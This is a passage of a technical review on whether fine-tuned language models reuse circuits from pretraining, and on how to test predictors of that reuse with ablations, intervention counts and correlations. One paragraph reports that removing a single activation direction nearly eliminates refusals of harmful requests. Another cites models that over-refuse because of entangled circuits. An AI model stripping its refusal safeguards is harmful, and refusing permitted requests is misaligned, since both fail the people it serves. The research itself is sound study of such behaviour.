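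A developer could not have told from overlap alone whether fine-tuning on one dataset would improve or reduce performance on another. In GPT-2 Small, a review dataset shared 36.75 percent of its connections with a question-answering dataset, and fine-tuning on the reviews cut performance on the questions by 48 percent. A second question-answering dataset shared 37 percent with the first, and fine-tuning on it more than tripled performance on the same questions. Across the four models, fine-tuning on one dataset improved performance on the other dataset for the same task in 23 of 24 cases, although the two often overlapped about as much as datasets for different tasks did.

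Li, Sen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adapts shared components to the first task, which makes them worse at the second. They tested this in two models by freezing the shared components and fine-tuning the rest. In all nine runs, the models did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2 to 84 percent. This fits their explanation, but freezing any large part of a model could have helped, because it limits how much training can disturb the model. They did not report results from freezing a random set of components of the same size, or how well the models learned the first task with the shared components frozen.

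If they are right, the shared components stayed in use but stopped doing their old job properly, which would be interference rather than reuse.

Counting shared connections can also understate how similarly two circuits work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traced circuits for matching verbs to subjects from several sets of inputs. The circuits differed in many of their connections, but the connections specific to one set worked nearly as well on the other sets as the connections common to all. For this reason, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) separately measures how many connections two tasks' circuits share and how well the circuit for one task performs the other.

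### Where a model changes most

Li, Sen and colleagues found that the layers fine-tuning changed most were often not the most important ones, so a developer who looks for important components in those layers may miss them. They measured change by how differently a layer's attention heads distributed their attention before and after fine-tuning, and importance by the total score of the layer's top connections. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while change was spread more evenly.

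The measures could explain part of this mismatch, because a layer's MLP block can make the layer important even when its attention patterns barely change. But the layers' overall activity, compared using CKA, also changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, whichever task the model had learned. Yan and colleagues likewise found more of the memorised-answer mechanism in layers just before those where they thought the weights had changed most.

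This is a reason to be cautious about any score that selects components by how much they change, including the SAE-based one. The zeroing test suggests that the features with the largest shifts did matter for mathematics, but Zhang and colleagues chose the layer in advance and compared features only within it.

### Circuits as forecasts of generalisation

Other researchers use circuits to predict whether a model will handle unfamiliar inputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measured how consistent a model's circuit is across variations of a task. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposed Dependency Depth Bias for choosing an image model and the Circuit Shift Score for monitoring one in use. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Circuit Alignment Score. All four measures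 use internal components, but the researchers checked each against accuracy.

| Measure | Circuits it uses | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit stability | One model's circuits for variations of a task | Accuracy on those variations |
| Dependency Depth Bias | The circuits of several candidate models | Accuracy on new kinds of image |
| Circuit Shift Score | One model's circuits on familiar and new images | Accuracy on the new images |
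| Circuit Alignment Score | One model's circuits for each class, in several kinds of image | Accuracy on a kind of image left out of training |

To calculate stability, Sun ranked a model's connections by how much ablating each one changes the model's performance, then correlated the rankings for variations of a task. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a long number to a short one produced a different ranking from adding a short number to a long one. Accuracy also differed, at 70 percent when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47 percent when the order was reversed. Sun did not fine-tune the model, and notes that the measure ignores similarities between algorithms, so two circuits could have different rankings while carrying out the same procedure.

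The Circuit Alignment Score compares circuits across kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons. Let *S*ᵢⱼ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class *i* in one kind of image and the circuit for class *j* in another. With *c* classes, the score is

(1/*c*) Σ *S*ᵢᵢ − (1/(*c*(*c* − 1))) Σ *S*ᵢⱼ,

where the second sum covers pairs of different classes. If the circuits for dogs, horses and so on have an average similarity of 0.8 to themselves and 0.3 to one another, the score is 0.5. Across 48 models, it had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the kind of image left out. Ordinary validation accuracy had a correlation of 0.73.

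This is a strong result for a measure that needs no images of the new kind. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a model with perfect accuracy on every kind of image must have circuits that stay similar across them. For less accurate models, they assume that better accuracy goes with a higher score and test this in their experiments. A high score means that a model handles dogs in much the same way in photographs and cartoons, but it does not show whether the model learned to do so in pretraining or in later training.

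In *Inside-Out*, Peng and colleagues tested how faithfully a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the model it came from. This is a necessary check on the circuit, but it involves only one model at a time. The supplement lists vision transformers fine-tuned from five sets of pretrained weights, so the researchers could also have traced circuits in the original models and looked for them in the fine-tuned ones.

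### Predicting a rule from components that oppose it

A measure of a model's internal components can correctly predict a behaviour even when those components work against it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one, so it rejects "())(", which the counting rule accepts.

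All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules give different answers, some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few classified strings by their first bracket. Accuracy on familiar strings therefore did not indicate which rule a model had learned.

Attention patterns predicted which rule a model would follow on new inputs. In some models, certain heads tracked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule, and these models usually followed that rule on new strings. But when Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule. In a second experiment, with 79 models trained to turn statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model followed, but ablating the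 heads responsible for the pattern did not change the models' behaviour on new sentences.

These models were trained from scratch, so the experiment does not measure reuse, but it shows that a component can reliably indicate a rule without helping to carry it out. Similarly, a feature or circuit that predicts the result of fine-tuning could be a by-product of the mechanism that produces that result. Only intervening in the fine-tuned model would show whether it is.

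## What the cases share and what a test of reuse would require

The table compares the seven cases. A causal test here means one in which researchers changed something inside a network, or in its starting weights, and measured the effect.

| Case | Predictor | Criterion | Route found | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability scores for image models | LogME, LEEP and others | Accuracy after fine-tuning, sometimes the gain from pretraining | Not examined | None |
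| Fifty versions of one language model | Few-shot accuracy, perplexity | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Not examined | None |
| ImageNet weights on medical images | None | AUC and similar measures | Scale of the weights in one network, learned values in another | Replacing the starting weights |
| Addition networks moved to subtraction | Effective number of neurons | Training time to 90% accuracy | Recruiting spare neurons, at least in part | Removing spare neurons before fine-tuning |
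| Reinforcement learning on meaningless rewards | Pass@*k* | Accuracy after training | Retrieving stored answers, in part | Patching activity and resetting layers |
| Circuits traced through fine-tuning | None | Old and new mechanisms compared | Keeping, rewiring or taking a shortcut through the old mechanism | Patching between models, ablation, pruning |
| Predictors built from internal components | SAE-based score, shared connections | Change in accuracy | Not established | Zeroing features, freezing shared components |

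Three rows have both a predictor and a causal test, but the researchers did not check the predictor against reuse in any of them. Sager and colleagues intervened before fine-tuning but not after, and neither Yan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used their interventions to test a predictor.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* comes closest to forecasting a mechanism. Its method predicts how much each component will affect the answer after fine-tuning. It begins with a very short round of training, on 1 percent of the data at 1 percent of the usual learning rate, to find the direction in which the weights move. It then assumes that full fine-tuning will continue in that direction for *K* times the distance. Let *E* be a component's estimated effect now, θ the current weights, Δθ their short movement, and *S* the rate at which the effect changes as the weights change. The forecast is

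*E* + ½ [*S*(θ) + *S*(θ + *K*Δθ)] · *K*Δθ,

averaged over ten values of *K*. The researchers judge these forecasts mainly by how well they guide later fine-tuning. Even a perfect forecast of which components will matter would not show whether they will do their old job, so it would cover only part of what reuse means.

### Name the mechanism and the unit in advance

A test of reuse needs a claim specific enough for an experiment to disprove. One example is the claim that certain attention heads in Llama-7B still find an object's place in the list after fine-tuning, and that accuracy on the box task depends on those heads.

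A claim of reuse also has to specify the unit being compared, such as heads, neurons or connections, because the result can depend on that choice. Li and Subramani used one common discovery method to measure how much of each circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of a task's examples. The median was 89 percent for heads and MLP blocks, but 4 percent for individual neurons. These circuits came from unchanged models, so a researcher who compared neurons before and after fine-tuning could mistake ordinary variation for the loss of a mechanism.

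Researchers should also fix the settings of the discovery method in advance. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much these settings matter in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once. Mahale combined different options for seven choices a researcher has to make, such as how to ablate components and how to score a circuit, using only options from published software and studies. About 7,600 combinations produced a circuit. Of these circuits, 48 percent lay mainly in the early layers and 44 percent mainly in the late ones, so a researcher who chose the settings after seeing the results could have reported either kind.

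A comparison of the original and fine-tuned models needs the same settings for both, but in the box study the researchers started from a different number of heads for each.

### Disable the mechanism in the fine-tuned model

Dependence can be measured by adapting the score that Li and Subramani use for circuits in a single model. Let *A* be the fine-tuned model's accuracy, *A*ₒ its accuracy after researchers ablate the old mechanism, and *A*ᵣ its average accuracy after they ablate random components of the same number and type. Then

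*R* = (*A*ᵣ − *A*ₒ) / *A*.

If the intact model solves 80 percent of problems, but only 24 percent without the old mechanism and 72 percent without randomly chosen components, *R* is (72 − 24)/80 = 0.6. Researchers should trace the mechanism on one set of problems and calculate *R* on another, so that a chance fit to the first set doesn't inflate *R*.

Ablating random components is a necessary but weak control. Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits of other tasks. With the same discovery method as before, removing a task's own heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29 points. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which many tasks seem to need. A high *R* could therefore mean that the fine-tuned model depends on parts that serve almost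 everything it does. Ablating the circuit of an unrelated task would help rule this out.

The ablation must also cover the whole mechanism. Sager and colleagues repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal most impaired addition. Accuracy fell below 50 percent after 23 removals in the concentrated networks and after 61 in the distributed ones. Both kinds of network ran the same algorithm, so removing the same number of neurons from each would have made the concentrated networks look more dependent on it.

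If *R* is low, the model may no longer use the old mechanism, or it may have a backup that takes over when that mechanism is disabled. Researchers can look for a backup by running the opposite ablation, which keeps the old mechanism and disables the rest. If accuracy stays high in both tests, the old mechanism and the rest of the model can each do the task alone.

None of this establishes that the old components still do the same job. To test that, researchers can copy the components' activity from one prompt to another, as Prakash and colleagues did to find which heads carried an object's place in the list. They should decide beforehand which answer from the model would count as success.

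### Measure how much circuits vary anyway

A difference between the circuits of a pretrained and a fine-tuned model is evidence of change only if it exceeds the differences found within one unchanged model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured differences within unchanged models for four tasks. They wrote a total of 32 variants of these tasks, changing details such as whether a sentence mentioned two people or three, and compared the circuits for pairs of variants in up to three models. Each circuit contained the top 5 percent of connections.

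For each of the 136 pairs, they tested whether one variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as the other variant's own circuit. The percentages come from the median Jaccard index in each group.

| Result of swapping the circuits | Pairs | Connections in common |
|---|---|---|
| Both worked | 43 | 70% |
| One worked | 86 | 71% |
| Neither worked | 7 | 62% |

Overlap was therefore a poor guide to whether the circuits were interchangeable. Using the same discovery method and circuit size, Owusu and colleagues found 64 to 66 percent overlap between base and instruction-tuned models. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuits about as much as changing the form of a task does, although the two studies used different tasks.

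One of the four tasks was a version of the box task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list reproduced 93 percent of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth. A researcher who traced the circuit with one kind of question before fine-tuning and another kind afterward could easily conclude that fine-tuning had replaced it.

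A circuit that works well may also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues traced a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from an equal mixture of addition and box problems. It reproduced 92 percent of the model's preference on addition and 70 percent on boxes, whereas circuits traced from only one kind of problem failed on the other. If a task contains different kinds of problems, researchers should test each kind separately.

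Different circuits can also do the same thing, as the earlier example of matching verbs to subjects showed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this in 75 circuits for copying rare and common words from earlier in a sequence. Even repeated tracings with words of similar frequency gave different circuits. The researchers suggest tracing a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results.

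Mahale's results seem to contradict this. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, and a test of what the circuits did found almost no agreement beyond chance. But Mahale varied the discovery settings, while the copying study kept them the same for each model and varied the input. Mahale's circuits also ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a pair at those two extremes can't have an index above 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, 27 percent of pairs led to different descriptions of the mechanism, compared with 42 percent for random circuits. So circuits do carry information, but comparing them requires a fixed size and fixed settings.

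As a practical baseline, researchers should trace the circuit several times in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, using fresh problems of the same kind each time, and record how much the results differ within each model. They can then check whether the circuits differ more between the two models than within each one.

### Decide how many interventions the claim needs

Each intervention tests one problem, so an experiment with few interventions can give the wrong answer by chance. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many interventions a claim about a mechanism requires. It also provides some of the best evidence that equally accurate networks can have different circuits.

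Researchers trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find the units that carried this information, they ran each network on two strings and copied the activity of some units from the second run into the first. The test succeeded if the network then answered as though it had read the second string. Ten networks needed two units to succeed more than 90 percent of the time, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

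Ordinary language models differed in the same way. Three versions of Qwen2.5 named the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. Changing the answer took copying two attention heads in the version with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in the versions with 0.5 billion and 3 billion. The test covered only heads at the last word of the prompt, so models with different counts might still follow the same overall procedure. The count also changed during the second half of one small language model's pretraining. At a stricter threshold of 95 percent, it went from two to three and back, while accuracy stayed between 97 and 99 percent. A change in circuit size after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism.

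Suppose that copying a set of heads changes the answer with probability μ, and a researcher wants to establish that μ is above a threshold τ. Let α be the accepted risk of making the claim when it is false. He and colleagues prove that the researcher needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / *D*\*

interventions. *D*\* is the average evidence from one intervention against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. For a single set of heads, it is

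*D*\* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

With a threshold of 0.9 and a risk of 5 percent, a true success rate of 0.95 gives a *D*\* of 0.0167 and a minimum of about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 0.91, *D*\* is 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The gap between the true rate and the threshold is a fifth as large, but the minimum is about 29 times as high, because near the threshold it grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. In audits of circuit claims, He and colleagues needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

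Smaller experiments can be badly misleading, especially if researchers try many sets of heads and report the best. When the best set was really half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice led to a false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts per set, and still 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

The number of interventions required can be estimated in advance from a small pilot. Before running their main tests, He and colleagues recorded claims about circuits in seven language models and predicted a range for the number of interventions each claim would need. They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number needed fell within the predicted range for 89 percent of the claims.

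How much testing a claim needs depends on its wording. A researcher can show that some set of three heads is enough by finding one such set, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every individual head and every pair. In one model, testing the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. A test of reuse can avoid this search because the components to test are already known from the pretrained model's circuit.

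He and colleagues mostly tested whether components were sufficient to change an answer, and they did not compare models before and after fine-tuning. Their refusal experiment came closer to testing dependence. In five models that refused 65 to 91 percent of harmful requests, they removed one direction of internal activity, and refusals fell to at most 1.4 percent. They needed 120 to 200 interventions per model to establish that refusals depended on such a direction. Researchers could test in much the same way whether accuracy falls by a stated amount without the old mechanism.

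### Match models in accuracy

The clearest test of a predictor uses pairs of models that are equally accurate after fine-tuning but differ in reuse. A score that tracks only accuracy should rank the model with more reuse higher in about half the pairs. With 30 independent pairs, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a score that ranks pairs correctly 75 percent of the time.

Some of the earlier cases suggest where to find such pairs. On the lymph-node images, ResNet50 and DeiT-S had nearly the same AUC but differed in how much they gained from learned weights. The two letter counters were almost equally accurate on strings with the shortcut, although one counted the wrong letter. Researchers could also fine-tune the same model on several datasets and select versions whose accuracies differ by less than accuracy varies between repeated training runs.

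Two mechanisms can give the same accuracy even if one is harder to measure. Sager and colleagues trained wider addition networks. The concentrated and distributed versions both had a test accuracy of 0.998 and used the same algorithm. They then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping accuracy at 95 percent, which left 33 to 98 neurons in the concentrated networks and 138 to 229 in the distributed ones.

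The measure of reuse should also pass a test on models whose mechanisms are already known. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar check on small transformers trained to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations first confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the models, and circuit tracing then detected the difference. The letter counters could serve the same purpose for reuse. A measure should be able to distinguish the model that still counts *a*s from the one that learned to count *b*s before it is used to test predictors.

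### Report the correlation with accuracy held fixed

Matching leaves out every model without a close counterpart. A partial correlation, the quantity *u*·*v* in the earlier derivation of the correlation bound, can use them all. If *p* (score with accuracy) and *q* (accuracy with reuse) are as before, and *t* is the correlation between score and reuse, then

partial correlation = (*t* − *pq*) / √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²)).

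Suppose that *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.4. Because *pq* is also 0.4, the partial correlation is zero. The score is modestly correlated with reuse, but only as much as one would expect if it tracked accuracy and had no other connection with reuse. It could still be a rough guide to reuse before fine-tuning, when the accuracy is unknown, but it would add nothing once the accuracy is known. For a partial correlation of 0.5, *t* would have to be about 0.66.

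Researchers should also report *t*, because the partial correlation alone can be misleading. Suppose a score measures only model size, and that size and reuse both raise accuracy but are unrelated to each other. Among equally accurate models, the smaller ones must have some other advantage, often more reuse. With *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.5 and *t* at zero, the partial correlation is −0.77, although the score and reuse are unrelated in the full set of models.

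Random error in the accuracies can cause the opposite mistake. In the first example, suppose only 80 percent of the variation in measured accuracy is real and the rest comes from chance differences between training runs. The measured *p* would fall to 0.72 and the measured *q* to 0.45, while *t* would stay at 0.4. The partial correlation would then be 0.13 instead of zero, so a useless score would look slightly informative. Fine-tuning each model several times and averaging the results reduces this error.

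### Test enough models and tasks

The unit of analysis is a pairing of a pretrained model with a task. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the 5 percent significance level, a study needs about

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)²

pairings, where *z* = ½ log((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). For a correlation of 0.5, *z* is 0.549 and *n* is about 29. A partial correlation that holds one variable fixed needs one more.

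That calculation assumes a perfect measure of reuse. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences, and researchers can estimate it by measuring reuse twice and correlating the results. A reliability of 0.6 multiplies the observable correlation by √0.6, which lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.39 and raises the number of pairings needed to about 50. The table gives approximate numbers for other correlations.

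| True correlation | Perfect measure of reuse | Reliability of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 24 |

A noisy measure of reuse weakens a partial correlation slightly more than an ordinary one. If accuracy and reuse have a true correlation of 0.5, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5 with this measure takes about 58 pairings.

More reliable measurement can partly replace extra models. Averaging two independent measurements, each with a reliability of 0.6, raises the reliability to 0.75 and reduces the number of pairings needed to detect an ordinary correlation of 0.5 from 50 to about 40. If most of the error comes from tracing circuits, researchers can repeat the tracing on the same fine-tuned models, but if it comes from differences between training runs, they have to fine-tune the models again.

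These numbers assume that the pairings are independent. Five models tested on ten tasks give 50 pairings, but results from the same model or the same task will tend to be similar, so they would provide less information than 50 independent pairings. Testing a wide range of models and tasks is therefore better than testing many combinations of a few.

A study of this size is feasible, since Agostinelli and colleagues used 171 pairings for image classification alone. It is harder to find tasks for which researchers can specify the pretrained mechanism well enough to disable it.

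### When accuracy is all that users need

A developer who wants an accurate model often has no reason to care how it works. If a classifier will be used on photographs like those in its test set, the developer only needs a score that reliably identifies the most accurate network.

The objection is weaker when a model will face new kinds of input. For example, the letter counter trained on the shortcut failed almost completely once the shortcut no longer held. Developers who know how future inputs will differ can test accuracy on those inputs, which is more direct and takes less work than tracing a circuit. Evidence about the mechanism is most useful when developers can't list the changes in advance, because it can help them choose which ones to test.

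Mechanisms also matter if someone plans to modify the model. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) studied models pretrained on two copying tasks and then fine-tuned to refuse one of them. After balanced pretraining, restoring a single component's activity recovered both tasks. After imbalanced pretraining, the tasks relied more on different components. Across a range of training settings, the degree of separation between the circuits correlated with how often the fine-tuned models refused when they should not have. The researchers attribute these refusals to entangled circuits. Accuracy on the original tasks would not show how entangled the circuits are.

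In another example, Sager and colleagues compressed their addition networks by removing neurons in order of strength, weakest first. The concentrated networks kept at least 90 percent accuracy until they had lost 62 percent of their neurons, while the distributed networks could lose only 20 percent. Before pruning, the two kinds of network had differed in accuracy by about two percentage points, so someone who wanted a smaller network would have needed to know more than their accuracy.

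### When several mechanisms fit the same model

A more fundamental objection is that a network may not have one identifiable mechanism to reuse. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce a small network's behaviour without error. It also found that a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation, and that several algorithms could match the network's internal computation perfectly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that completed the sentences with two names perfectly, although they shared only 4.1 percent of their parts.

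These findings are a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found the only mechanism, or who treats low overlap as proof of a new one. They matter less for claims that a model depends on a particular set of heads, because researchers can disable those heads and measure whether accuracy falls, even if other circuits fit the model equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses judging explanations by whether they allow people to predict or manipulate a network, and an ablation test meets the second standard.

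The other half of reuse, doing the same job, is more exposed to the objection because it requires an interpretation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a partial way round this. Their method estimates whether two models use the same procedure without first describing it:

1. Make an altered copy of each model by changing components outside its circuit. The copy should still follow the same procedure.
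2. Compare the copy's internal activity with that of its original and with that of the other model.
3. Repeat this many times. If the copies resemble the other model as often as they resemble their originals, the two models probably share a procedure. The score is then close to 1. If the copies always resemble their originals more, it is 0.

The researchers tested the method on models that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. The method distinguished the six solutions even though all 600 models were more than 96 percent accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the sentences with two names, the average score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two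 families, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits.

Sun and Toneva's method, applied to a model before and after fine-tuning, could show whether the procedure had survived, without anyone having to agree on a description of it. But the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so researchers would still have to find the circuit. It also can't show that the old components still carry out the procedure. A fine-tuned model that had relearned the same algorithm with new neurons might score highly, and only ablating the old neurons would reveal the difference.

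Estimates of dependence may also differ among plausible circuits. Researchers can calculate *R* for each circuit and publish the range. If *R* is between 0.5 and 0.7 for every circuit that passes the initial checks, the fine-tuned model depends on the old mechanism whichever circuit is right. If *R* ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, the experiment has not settled the question for that model, and researchers should leave the model out when scoring a predictor.
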